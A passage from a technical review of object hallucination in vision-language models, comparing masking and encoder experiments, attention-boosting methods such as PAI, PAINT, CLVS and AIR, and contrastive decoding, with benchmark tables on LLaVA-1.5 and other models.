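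Wang and colleagues, who found equal attention to real and invented objects in layers 20 to 27, used masking to sort inventions into two types. For each invented object in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images, they did the following:

1. Average the word's attention to each image token over layers 20 to 27.
2. Choose the tokens with the highest averages.
3. Cover the matching patches in the photograph.
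4. Have the model write a new caption.

If the object disappeared, they classified it as visual uncertainty. These cases usually involved ambiguous regions, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that became a "bowl". If the object stayed, they classified it as contextual prior. In those cases, the model's attention moved to other regions, which the logit lens decoded as objects actually in the picture, but the model still named the invented object, such as the microwave. About two thirds of the invented objects depended on the attended regions, and one third persisted without them.

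The larger group is a problem for the idea that weak attention causes hallucination. When the model writes "bowl", it already attends strongly to the patch that misleads it, so attending to that patch more would only add to the wrong evidence. To avoid the error, the model would need to interpret the patch correctly or attend to other patches that show what the object is.

*VOPE* (2025) found a similar contrast in example attention maps from LLaVA-1.5, between an object the model invented on request and one it invented by mistake. When asked to imagine objects that weren't in the picture, the model paid little attention to the image as it named "people". When it mistakenly included a "bowl" in its description of the picture, it attended heavily to the wrong region.

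### How far to trust the two-to-one ratio

The ratio depends on what it means for an object to disappear. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when an object disappears after researchers disturb the image, this shows that the model is sensitive to the image, but not that it misread the region. Che and colleagues give an example in which the model attends to a real baseball when it mentions a baseball glove that isn't there. If researchers cover the ball, the glove may disappear because nothing suggests it any more. The masking test would classify this as visual uncertainty, although the model recognised the ball correctly and added the glove from habit.

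Masking can also lead researchers to attribute an invented object to the context when it came from the image. If a misleading region covers many patches and they mask only a few, the model may still name the object.

Masking also changes the text, because the model rewrites its caption from the beginning. An invented object may disappear only because the new caption is worded differently. The text-inertia test avoids this by keeping the text before the invented object fixed. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same object, and subtracting the share of objects that fail one test from 100% doesn't give the share that fail the other.

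The two studies also differ on what the model's internal representation of a misread region decodes to. In Wang and colleagues' study, the regions the model attended to when it invented an object usually didn't decode to that object. In the other study, the papayas did decode to apples and oranges, so Wang and colleagues' logit-lens detector would probably have accepted those apples as real.

Wang and colleagues chose a different remedy for each of the two types. They kept the mask for invented objects that disappeared, and for those that persisted, they combined the model's prediction with the logit-lens output for the most attended region. Together, these remedies lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 49.8% to 26.8%. On AMBER, the share of real objects that its captions covered stayed about the same, at 51.2% compared with 51.0%. This suggests that the classification is useful even if it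 misclassifies some objects.

### Errors inside the vision encoder

Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, traced part of the problem to the encoder, before the language model receives anything. In the encoder's middle layers, attention concentrates on a small set of image tokens. The other tokens get little attention, but their value vectors influence the output more than one would expect from their small weights. For the 25% of tokens with the least attention, Kim and colleagues replaced the value vectors in these layers with the average for the image, which removed whatever was specific to each token.

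The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. The controls apply the same replacement to an equal number of other tokens.

| Tokens replaced in the encoder's middle layers | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 13.3% |
| Random 25% | 39.6% | 12.6% |
| 25% with the most attention | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| 25% with the least attention | 30.8% | 9.6% |

The random control lowered CHAIR-S by more than five points, so some invented objects disappear after almost any disturbance of the image. Che and colleagues tried other replacement values for the tokens they selected, but to measure this effect they would also have needed to zero randomly chosen tokens. Zeroing the least-attended tokens still lowered CHAIR-S much more. The F1 score for objects in the captions barely changed, from 74.2 to 74.1, so the improvement didn't come from naming fewer real objects.

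Kim and colleagues also measured how the replacement changed the probability of each object word while keeping the original captions fixed, so the results were not affected by a new caption diverging from the original. The average log-probability fell by 0.156 for invented objects and by 0.020 for real ones, which are falls in probability of about 14% and 2%. Most of the probability of the invented words remained, so the encoder's weak signals are only part of the cause.

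The same change raised the language model's average visual attention share from 8.9% to 14.7%, although Kim and colleagues didn't edit its attention. Its weak attention to the image may therefore be partly a result of what the encoder sends it. Researchers who measured only the language model would find low attention together with many invented objects and could mistake the low attention for the cause.

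The effect was much smaller in newer models. CHAIR-S fell from 31.4% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.6% to 27.8% in InternVL2.5. This part of the encoder may cause less of the remaining error in those models.

### The mixed account

The evidence fits an account in which text and image both contribute to each word. Let $z_{\text{text}}(w)$ be the logit of word $w$ without the image, and $\Delta_{\text{image}}(w)$ the change when the model receives the image. Then

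$$z(w) = z_{\text{text}}(w) + \Delta_{\text{image}}(w)$$

A model names an invented object when that object's total score is higher than those of the alternatives. The high score can come from the text, from a misread region of the image, or from both.

In this example with invented numbers, the model chooses between "microwave" and "bowl". The kitchen has a bowl and a bread bin but no microwave. Each cell gives the value for "microwave" and then for "bowl".

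| Source of the error | Text alone | Image adds | Total | Word without the image | Word with the bread bin masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly text | 6.0 / 3.0 | −0.5 / +1.2 | 5.5 / 4.2 | microwave | microwave |
| Mostly image | 2.5 / 3.0 | +2.0 / +1.2 | 4.5 / 4.2 | bowl | bowl |
| Both | 4.0 / 3.0 | +0.5 / +1.2 | 4.5 / 4.2 | microwave | bowl |

In the last column, masking the bread bin sets the image's effect on "microwave" to −0.5. In the row where both the text and the image contribute, the model still produces "microwave" without the image, so the text-inertia test would point to the language prior. The word also disappears when researchers mask the bread bin, so the masking test would point to the image. Both tests would be partly right, because the model would produce "bowl" instead if either the text or the bread bin favoured "microwave" less.

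Weak attention has a limited role in this account because more attention to the image could correct some invented objects and strengthen others. If more attention doubled everything the image adds to each word's score, "bowl" would outscore "microwave" by 5.4 to 5.0 whether the error came mostly from the text or from both sources. If the error came mostly from the image, "microwave" would outscore "bowl" by 6.5 to 5.4, and its lead would grow from 0.3 to 1.1.

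Nobody has yet measured how many of the objects that models actually invent belong in each row. That would require running both tests on the same invented objects, with the preceding text fixed each time, and on correctly named objects from the same positions as a control.

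## Raising the attention weights of image tokens

If weak attention to the image causes invented objects, increasing it should remove them. Several methods increase it while the model runs, without retraining, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B the best of them halve the share of captions that contain an invented object. But when Jiang and colleagues boosted image attention in each part of the network separately, boosts in the first 19 of 32 layers removed many invented objects, while boosts in the last 13 made almost no difference.

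### How PAI changes the scores

Most later work starts from PAI (Pay Attention to Image), which Liu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for text inertia. Each time the model generates a token, PAI does the following:

1. In every attention head, take the scores that the current position gives to the image tokens, before the softmax.
2. Add a fraction α of each score's absolute value to that score.
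3. Apply the softmax, so that all the weights sum to 1 again.
4. Run the model a second time without the image and subtract part of that prediction from the normal one.

For an image token $j$, the second step is

$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|$$

The boost starts at the layer where the start-of-text token becomes an attention sink. Liu and colleagues argue that shallow layers are still encoding content, and that a sink appears only when a head has more attention than it needs, which would be more useful on the image. They use the similarity of the hidden states to find this layer. When Zhao and colleagues reran PAI on LLaVA models, they started the boost at layer 3, so it covered nearly the whole network.

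Here is one head with five tokens, invented scores and α = 0.5:

| Token | Score | Weight | Score with PAI | Weight with PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch showing the refrigerator | 2 | 11.2% | 3 | 25.5% |
| Image patch showing the wall | 0 | 1.5% | 0 | 1.3% |
| Image patch showing the floor | −2 | 0.2% | −1 | 0.5% |
| Start-of-text token | 4 | 82.9% | 4 | 69.3% |
| The word "kitchen" | 1 | 4.1% | 1 | 3.5% |

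The image's share of attention rises from 13% to 27%. The scores of 2 and −2 each rise by 1, which multiplies their weights by $e^1 \approx 2.7$ before the softmax rescales them. The wall's score stays at 0, and its weight falls slightly because the other patches' weights have grown.

Liu and colleagues write that PAI intervenes less on heads with lower attention values. That is true of scores near zero, but a strongly negative score also means low attention, and it gets a large boost. For example, a score of −6 becomes −3, which multiplies the weight by 20 before rescaling.

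PAI keeps the ranking of image tokens by attention score for any α below 1. At α = 0.5, it multiplies positive scores by 1.5 and negative scores by 0.5, which spreads the positive scores further apart and moves the negative ones closer together. How much the change to the negative scores matters depends on how many image tokens have them.

The last step uses a weight γ, which Liu and colleagues set to 1.1:

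$$p = \gamma\, p(\text{with image}) - (\gamma - 1)\, p(\text{text only})$$

Suppose "microwave" has a probability of 0.50 with the image and 0.70 from the text alone, and "bowl" has 0.40 and 0.10. The adjusted values are 0.48 and 0.43, so the lead of "microwave" over "bowl" shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05.

### A narrow window between no effect and broken captions

Liu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs in detail at different values of α. F1 measures how well the objects in the captions match those in the photographs. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that F1 combines object recall with a precision of 1 − CHAIR-I.

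| α | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 | Implied object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PAI | 46.2% | 13.8% | 75.9 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 13.8% | 76.9 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 47.4% | 13.6% | 76.9 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 12.4% | 76.9 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 6.8% | 74.7 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 62.6 | 47% |

PAI has little effect up to α = 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.5, CHAIR-S falls by 18 points and F1 by two. At 0.6, hardly any captions contain an invented object, but the captions also omit more than half of the real ones. At 0.7, the answers became so unbalanced that Liu and colleagues stopped the experiment.

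Part of this abruptness comes from the formula. The boost is inside an exponent, so each equal step in α multiplies the weight by the same factor. For a token with a score of 8, α values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 multiply the weight by about 25, 55 and 120 before rescaling. The useful range for LLaVA is narrow, and the best setting differs between models. Shikra needed α = 0.6, where its CHAIR-S fell from 56.2% to 37.2% and its F1 rose from 74.6 to 76.7. At 0.7 its F1 dropped to 64.9. MiniGPT-4 responded at only α = 0.2, where its CHAIR-S fell from 31.6% to 21.2% with no loss in F1. Liu and colleagues relate these differences partly to the number of image tokens, which is far smaller in MiniGPT-4.

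The size of the effect also depends on how the model picks its words. With beam search, which keeps several candidate captions while generating, PAI cut LLaVA's CHAIR-S from 46.4% to 21.8%. With nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, CHAIR-S fell only from 58.2% to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that many invented objects remain among those candidates even after PAI has made the correct ones more likely.

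### Separating the boost from the subtraction

On LLaVA, most of PAI's improvement comes from the boost. With α fixed at 0.5, CHAIR-S stayed between 23.4% and 25.0% as γ rose from 1.1 to 2.0. At α = 0.1 and γ = 1.1, where the boost is weak, LLaVA did no better than without PAI. On MiniGPT-4, γ had a large effect. Raising it to 2.0 cut CHAIR-S from 21.2% to 8.4% but also lowered F1 from 70.3 to 64.3.

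Zhao and colleagues found that, in their sample, the boost alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 52.2% to 33.6%, and adding the subtraction lowered it to 30.8%.

The effect of the starting layer is less predictable. When Liu and colleagues boosted every layer of LLaVA, CHAIR-S fell further, from 24.6% to 20.6%, but F1 dropped by four points. MiniGPT-4 barely changed. Shikra lost the entire benefit, with a CHAIR-S of 56.4% against 56.2% without PAI, although its later layers still received the same boost. In Shikra, then, extra late-layer attention to the image was not enough to reduce invented objects.

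### Raising the whole image by the same amount

If the benefit depended on the total amount of attention to the image, a uniform boost should also work. Liu and colleagues tested one, adapted from an earlier method called Prompt Highlighter, by adding 1.0 to the attention score of every image token. This multiplies each token's weight by 2.7 before rescaling. In a head with 10% of its attention on the image, the share rises to 23%.

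Invented objects became more common, with CHAIR-S rising from 46.2% to 52.8% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.0% to 46.6% in the 13B version, while PAI lowered it to 23.4% and 33.0%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because PAI also includes the subtraction and its boost may have been much stronger, since it adds more than 1.0 to any score further than 2 from zero. A larger constant might have worked. But the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the explanation, in which the model hallucinates because the image as a whole gets too little attention and any increase helps.

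PAI widens the existing gaps in attention between favoured patches, which may explain the difference. It relies on the assumption that the model has already learned in training to attend to roughly the right patches. Liu and colleagues show attention maps for one picture, in which the boosted model attends more closely to the objects it names. This fits the assumption, but it is only one example.

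### Small and uneven gains on questions

PAI has a much smaller effect on yes/no questions than on captions. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.8% when each question was asked separately, and from 85.7% to 87.5% when the questions were asked in a conversation. Liu and colleagues expected this, because a one-word answer is too short for much text inertia to develop.

The rerun by Zhao and colleagues suggests that even these gains may not come from the extra attention. On POPE questions from three image collections, the boost alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by about one point on each of the random, popular and adversarial splits. Adding the text-only subtraction brought accuracy slightly above the original model's, for example from 71.9% to 72.6% on the adversarial split. But in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the boost alone raised accuracy by about one point.

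The boost's side effects also differ between the two model sizes. On the general benchmark MME, it raised the 7B model's score from 756.7 to 767.5 but lowered the 13B model's from 760.8 to 730.8. The 13B model lost most of those points on reading text in images and answering questions about position.

Liu and colleagues also tested PAI on harder questions from MMHal-Bench, which has 96 image-question pairs. PAI helped with attributes, questions about absent objects and overall descriptions, but made no noticeable difference to comparisons or spatial relations. Separately, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated descriptions of 50 photographs from 1 to 10. With PAI, LLaVA's average rating rose from 5.62 to 6.46 for accuracy and from 5.24 to 5.36 for detail. The detail rating suggests that the captions didn't become noticeably less detailed, although they appear to have named fewer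 real objects, judging by COCO's labels. This is only a rough check because it used 50 photographs and a model as the judge.

### PAINT and the choice of image tokens

Arif and colleagues object that PAI boosts every image token, including irrelevant ones, and may therefore amplify noise. Their method, PAINT, boosts only two groups of image tokens. It selects them before the language model runs, using the attention of the encoder's CLS token, which summarises the whole picture.

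- Local tokens are the patches that the CLS token attends to most in layer 1 of the encoder. Arif and colleagues take them to carry details, such as a bird's eyes and beak.
- Summary tokens are the patches that it attends to most in layer 24, the last one. They are often in the background, and Arif and colleagues take them to hold information about the image as a whole.

PAINT uses PAI's formula with a separate strength for each group, α for local tokens and β for summary tokens. In the preferred setting, each group contains 25% of the image tokens (144 of 576), with α = 0.7 and β = 0.4. With this setting, CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 was 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for the original model and 24.6% for PAI. CHAIR-I was 4.0%, and F1 fell from 75.9 to 71.8.

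The figures for the original model and for PAI match those in Liu and colleagues' table to the decimal. Arif and colleagues probably copied them, in which case PAINT ran on a different sample of images. With 500 captions and a CHAIR-S of around 50%, the margin of error is about four points in either direction, and different papers report between 46% and 53% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

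The dose-response for α is even more abrupt than PAI's:

| α (local tokens) | Average caption length | CHAIR-S | F1 | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.9 | 47.4% | 77.5 | 12.7% |
| 0.3 | 96.0 | 47.2% | 77.0 | 12.4% |
| 0.4 | 97.3 | 48.2% | 76.8 | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.9 | 49.4% | 77.0 | 13.3% |
| 0.7 | 179.7 | 18.0% | 72.0 | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 41.1 | 4.6% | 51.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 1.0% | 8.7 | 6.1% |

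As α rises from 0.5 to 0.7, CHAIR-S falls by 31 points and the captions become 80% longer. Longer captions usually contain more invented objects, so the boosted model must be filling the extra length with something else, possibly repetition. One of Liu and colleagues' sample PAI captions, for a picture of a park bench, has two nearly identical sentences placing the bench in the middle with trees and bushes behind it. At α = 0.8 the captions shrink to less than half their normal length, and at 0.9 they name almost no objects.

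The table for β is unreliable. Its rows for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 exactly repeat the rows for α = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, including the caption lengths. The caption length at β = 0.4 is 179.7, the same as at α = 0.7, while another table gives 187.8 for what appears to be the same setting. Arif and colleagues say that results improve gradually as β rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but even the printed numbers don't change up to 0.3 and then drop by 31 points. So the evidence doesn't show what boosting the summary tokens contributes.

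A third table is more useful, because it varies the share of image tokens in each group with α and β fixed. With 10% of the tokens, CHAIR-S was 44.0%. With 15% it was 38.2%, with an F1 of 77.2 and an average length of 101.2, which is close to normal. CHAIR-S fell to 29.6% with 20% of the tokens and 12.8% with 30%, but at 30% the average length was 246.3 and F1 had fallen to 67.8. The 15% setting is the best sign that PAINT can remove invented objects without otherwise changing the captions much, though the reduction is only about a quarter as large as in the headline result.

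Whether the choice of tokens matters is still open. Researchers could test this by boosting the same number of randomly chosen image tokens at the same strength. PAINT's selection is also in some tension with the finding that image tokens which act as sinks inside the language model pass on almost no content. Arif and colleagues select summary tokens from the encoder, so the two groups may not overlap, but if they do, part of PAINT's boost goes to tokens that pass on little content.

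### Sharing attention between heads

Jiang and colleagues start from their observation that heads attend to different objects when the model invents one. Their method gives each image token the same boost in every head of a layer, based on the average across the $H$ heads:

$$\tilde{s}_j^{(h)} = s_j^{(h)} + \frac{\alpha}{H} \sum_{h'=1}^{H} \big|s_j^{(h')}\big|$$

Suppose a patch has a score of 4 in one head and 0 in another. At α = 0.5, PAI adds 2 in the first head and nothing in the second, while this method adds 1 in both. The total boost is the same, but with this method the second head attends more to the patch.

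Jiang and colleagues intend this to favour patches that many heads agree on. Taking the absolute value weakens this rationale, as it does in PAI, because a patch that every head scores at −6 gets a boost of 3, while one that every head scores at 2 gets a boost of 1.

They applied the method to the layers where they had found lower attention for invented objects (layers 6 to 19 in LLaVA-1.5). The method involves no subtraction, so the model runs only once per token.

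| Model | CHAIR-S without boost | CHAIR-S with PAI | CHAIR-S with head averaging | F1 without boost | F1 with head averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.8% | 33.0% | 25.8% | 78.2 | 77.3 |
| Shikra-7B | 57.6% | 38.6% | 23.8% | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 31.8% | 23.2% | 21.4% | 71.1 | 70.8 |

F1 falls by less than one point in three of the four models, which makes these results cleaner than PAINT's. To test the effect of head averaging, Jiang and colleagues ran PAI's boost, without the subtraction, in the same layers. The results were close on LLaVA-1.5-7B (26.6% for PAI's boost and 25.0% for head averaging) but far apart on Shikra (45.8% and 23.8%). Agreement between heads may therefore matter in some models, but in LLaVA the simpler boost produces nearly all of the effect.

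Raising the attention weights helps mainly with long captions. When Jiang and colleagues limited captions to 128 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 52.4% to 24.8%. With a limit of 64 tokens, it fell only from 23.8% to 18.2%, while ordinary beam search, which does not change attention, reached 17.6%.

### Carrying attention from layer to layer

Zhao and colleagues try to prolong the brief attention that the model gives the right object around layer 14. Their method, Cross-Layer Vision Smoothing (CLVS), carries earlier attention forward in four steps:

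1. In layer 1, give all image tokens the same position index, which removes the model's tendency to favour the bottom of the picture.
2. Record the highest weight that any head gives each image token. This record is the vision memory, $m$.
3. In every later layer, mix each head's weights with the memory, rescale them to sum to 1, and update the memory.
4. Stop once the model seems confident about its next word.

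With the settings that Zhao and colleagues chose, the mixing and the update are

$$\hat{a}_j^{(\ell)} = 0.8\,a_j^{(\ell)} + 0.2\,m_j^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad m_j^{(\ell)} = 0.8\,m_j^{(\ell-1)} + 0.2\,\max_h a_{j,h}^{(\ell)}$$

If the memory stores a weight of 5% for an image patch and a head now gives that patch only 0.5%, the head's new weight is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4% before rescaling. Unlike PAI, the method changes the weights after the softmax. It still tends to raise the image's total share of attention, because the memory keeps the highest weight from any head.

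CLVS estimates the model's confidence by applying the logit lens at each layer and measuring how evenly the probability is spread over the ten most likely words. It stops smoothing once the spread falls below a threshold. On average, CLVS increased attention to the object in question by 32% in layers 15 to 17, but after layer 17 the model no longer gave the object extra attention.

CLVS lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 52.2% to 33.0%, with F1 nearly unchanged at 75.9. PAI's boost alone did about as well in the same experiment. On AMBER's yes/no questions, CLVS raised accuracy from 72.1% to 76.2%, whereas PAI's boost alone lowered it to 70.3%. CLVS's gain was more than a shift toward answering "no", which can raise accuracy because many of AMBER's correct answers are "no". The recall of its "no" answers rose from 63.0% to 69.9%, while their precision stayed at about 92%.

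### Editing twenty heads

The attention-imbalance account, which attributes hallucination to attention out of proportion to a token's information, also led to a method called AIR, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*. They removed one head at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how much the probabilities of invented and real words fell. They then targeted the 20 heads whose removal lowered the probabilities of invented words most relative to those of real words. In these heads the text received 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 2.4 times in the average head.

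When one of the 20 heads gives too much attention to the text, AIR multiplies the head's weights on text by 0.1 and its weights on the image by 3.5. A head that gave the text 5.1 times as much attention as the image then gives the image 6.9 times as much as the text. A second component moves each weight part of the way towards the average.

With both components, CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 51.8% to 28.8%. Most of the drop came from changing the balance between text and image, which alone lowered CHAIR-S to 32.1%. Evening out the weights alone lowered it only to 48.6%. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general skills such as recognition, reading and arithmetic, rose from 27.6 to 32.0, so the method doesn't appear to lower CHAIR-S by damaging the model. The results were similar on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Shikra.

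AIR lowers attention to text and raises attention to the image at the same time, so its success can't show which of the two matters. AD-HH, another method in Sun and colleagues' comparison, also selects heads associated with hallucination, but it only sets their attention to text to zero. In the same test, it lowered CHAIR-S to 35.2%, which is more than two thirds of AIR's improvement, without multiplying any image weight. Removing text attention completely also lowered the MM-Vet score to 23.5. Still, much of the benefit of raising image attention in these heads may come from lowering text attention.

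### The layers where a boost works

Researchers report gains from boosts across almost the whole network (PAI), from layer 2 to wherever the model becomes confident (CLVS), in layers 6 to 19 (Jiang and colleagues) and in 20 individual heads (AIR). If all these boosts work, it becomes difficult to argue that the fault lies in the late layers. The best evidence on this comes from Jiang and colleagues, who applied the same boost to four parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B in turn:

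| Layers with the boost | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7 |
| 1–5 | 31.0% | 10.4% | 77.1 |
| 6–19 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1 |
| 20–27 | 53.4% | 14.3% | 77.5 |
| 28–32 | 53.4% | 15.7% | 77.2 |

The last five layers attend least to the image, but boosting them made no meaningful difference. CHAIR-S changed by 0.4 points, or two captions out of 500. Boosting layers 20 to 27 lowered CHAIR-I slightly and left CHAIR-S unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that real and invented objects receive equal attention in these layers, so it makes sense that adding more attention there does little to help.

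Boosting attention to the image in layers 1 to 5 cut the number of captions with invented objects by two fifths and raised F1 slightly. This is surprising because LLaVA already gives the image a large share of its attention in layer 1, and *HaloProbe* found little difference between real and invented objects in the first ten layers. A boost can therefore work in layers that show no shortage of attention, so its success is not evidence of a shortage.

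The pattern matches the knockout experiments more closely. Boosting attention to the image seems to help in roughly the layers where blocking it damages LLaVA's captions, and in the later layers neither boosting nor blocking it changes much.

One objection is that the boost was too weak in the late layers. The same α doesn't produce the same share of attention in every layer, and a layer that gives the image very little may still give it very little after the boost. Jiang and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out, because it used one strength for all four ranges. The late layers might also need a boost in the earlier ones before they can make use of their own, but the results for PAI are evidence against this. In the same study, PAI's boost reached a CHAIR-S of 26.6% when it covered only layers 6 to 19, and the complete method, which covers a wider range of layers and adds the subtraction,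 reached 24.2%. The late layers can't have contributed more than a small part of the effect.

When Zhao and colleagues let CLVS's smoothing run to the final layer instead of stopping early, the share of invented objects in AMBER captions rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, still below the unmodified model's 7.1%. They suggest that many tokens, such as articles and word endings, follow from the preceding text, and that more attention to the image does harm when the model generates them. AIR is a partial exception to the pattern, since some of its 20 attention heads are in the upper layers. But the heads are densest in the middle layers, and Sun and colleagues edit all 20 together, so the contribution of the upper ones is unknown.

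A weaker claim about attention could still be true. Raising attention to image tokens in the early and middle layers could correct a cause of hallucination if it transferred more image content for the late layers to use. The problem would then be poor transfer of image content in layers 1 to 19, not weak attention to the image in the late layers.

### Weaker effects in newer models

Nearly all of these results come from LLaVA-1.5, Shikra, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which date from 2023. Zhao and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Next, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, with the same PAI settings in all three models. The table gives results for CLVS and for PAI's boost without the subtraction.

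| Model | CHAIR-S without boost | With PAI's boost | With CLVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52.6% | 40.2% | 43.8% |
| LLaVA-Next | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.2% |

On LLaVA-Next, PAI's boost reduced the number of captions with an invented object by one, out of 500. It did slightly better on AMBER, where the share of captions with an invented object fell from 46.1% to 42.2% while the captions covered a little more of the real objects. The weak result could be due to tuning. PAI's effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B almost disappeared when α dropped from 0.5 to 0.4, so 0.5 may be the wrong value for LLaVA-Next. Having to find the right value for every new model would be a practical drawback, since the method is meant to work without training.

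Zhao and colleagues tested CLVS, without its position step, on Qwen2.5-VL (released in 2025) using AMBER's yes/no questions. Overall accuracy went from 86.5% to 86.6%. On questions about whether an object exists, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 95.0%, whereas in LLaVA-1.5-7B it rose from 71.4% to 80.1%. Qwen2.5-VL had little room to improve on these questions, so detailed captions would be a better test. Still, editing the vision encoder also helped newer models much less than LLaVA-1.5.

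## Subtracting what the model predicts without a clear image

Contrastive decoding changes the model's final scores, not its attention. For every token, the model runs once on the normal input and once on a degraded one, and the method subtracts part of the second prediction from the first. If the second prediction mostly reflects the language prior, the subtraction should lower the scores of words the model favors regardless of the image. Researchers at first reported gains of several points on POPE. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traced those gains to two side effects: more "yes" answers and less randomness in choosing words. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's internals and found that the best-known version of the method shifts correct and incorrect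 answers in the same direction.

### The formula and its safeguard

For each candidate token $y$, the new logit is

$$z_{\text{cd}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,z(y) - \alpha\,z'(y)$$

where $z$ comes from the normal run, $z'$ from the degraded run, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At the usual setting of $\alpha = 1$, this equals $z + (z - z')$, so each token gains whatever it loses when the input gets worse.

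The subtraction can promote absurd words. Suppose "bowl" has a logit of 4 in the normal run and 3 in the degraded run, while "giraffe" has −2 and −10. The new logits are 5 for "bowl" and 6 for "giraffe", although the normal run makes "bowl" about 400 times more probable. Contrastive decoding therefore usually comes with an adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps only the tokens that satisfy

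$$p(y) \ge \beta \max_w p(w)$$

Here $p$ is the probability in the normal run and $\beta$ is usually 0.1, so a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the top one to be kept. "Giraffe" is less probable than that, so it is removed.

### Three ways to degrade the input

The main versions differ only in how they produce the degraded run:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image, $v' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,v + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha$ sets how much of the original picture $v$ remains and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. With the details gone, the model should fall back on what usually appears together.
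- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and puts a misleading role in front of the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector".
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive in the early layers of the language model and keeps only a few of the least informative ones. The second run repeats only the remaining layers on a much shorter input, which makes it cheaper than a full run.

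PAI's second component removes the image altogether, and so does NoLan, the method that Ren and colleagues built on their diagnosis of the language prior. In that case $z'$ is the text-only logit, and the formula becomes

$$z_{\text{cd}}(y) = z_{\text{text}}(y) + (1+\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{image}}(y)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction doubles everything the image adds. In the earlier bread bin example, this helps when the text favours the microwave but hurts when the model has misread the picture.

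### Two answers to the same question

For a yes/no question, only the margin $m = z(\text{yes}) - z(\text{no})$ matters, and a positive margin means "yes". The subtraction changes it to $m + \alpha(m - m')$, where $m'$ is the margin in the degraded run. Suppose a user asks whether there is a microwave in the kitchen photograph, which has none, and the model wrongly leans towards "yes". With invented numbers and $\alpha = 1$:

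| Degraded run | Normal margin | Degraded margin | New margin | Probability of "yes" before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leans towards "yes" | +0.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 60% → 35% |
| leans towards "no" | +0.4 | −1.4 | +2.2 | 60% → 90% |

In the first row, the model still identifies a kitchen in the degraded image and favours "yes" because kitchens often have microwaves. The subtraction lowers the score for "yes" and corrects the answer. In the second row, the noise hides so much that the model detects no microwave and answers "no". The subtraction then penalises "no" and makes the wrong answer, "yes", more certain. So the method depends on the degraded run favouring the hallucinated answer.

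### The gains as first reported

Ren and colleagues tabulate the gains in the form researchers usually reported. On POPE's COCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% on the random split, from 81.9% to 85.4% on the popular split and from 79.0% to 80.9% on the adversarial split. ICD raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 80.7% to 86.4% on the random split and by about five points on the other two.

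The baseline in all these comparisons is direct sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. This works poorly for yes/no questions, because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 91% will still answer wrongly 9% of the time. Greedy decoding avoids these errors by always taking the most probable token.

### More "yes" answers

Yin and colleagues first tested the methods with greedy decoding, which removes random sampling from the comparison. The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes". Each cell below gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, then its share of "yes" answers.

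| | Normal run | With VCD | VCD's noisy run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random split | 87.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 46.4% | 76.7% / 28.2% |
| GQA, adversarial split | 80.9% / 54.0% | 78.0% / 63.3% | 71.5% / 41.3% |

The noisy run answers "yes" less often than the normal run, so the second row of the microwave example is the typical case. On the COCO split, the model answers "yes" too rarely, and the extra "yes" answers from VCD recover real objects that it had missed. On the GQA split, it already answers "yes" too often, and VCD makes this worse. SID changed the results on both splits in the same directions, but by smaller amounts.

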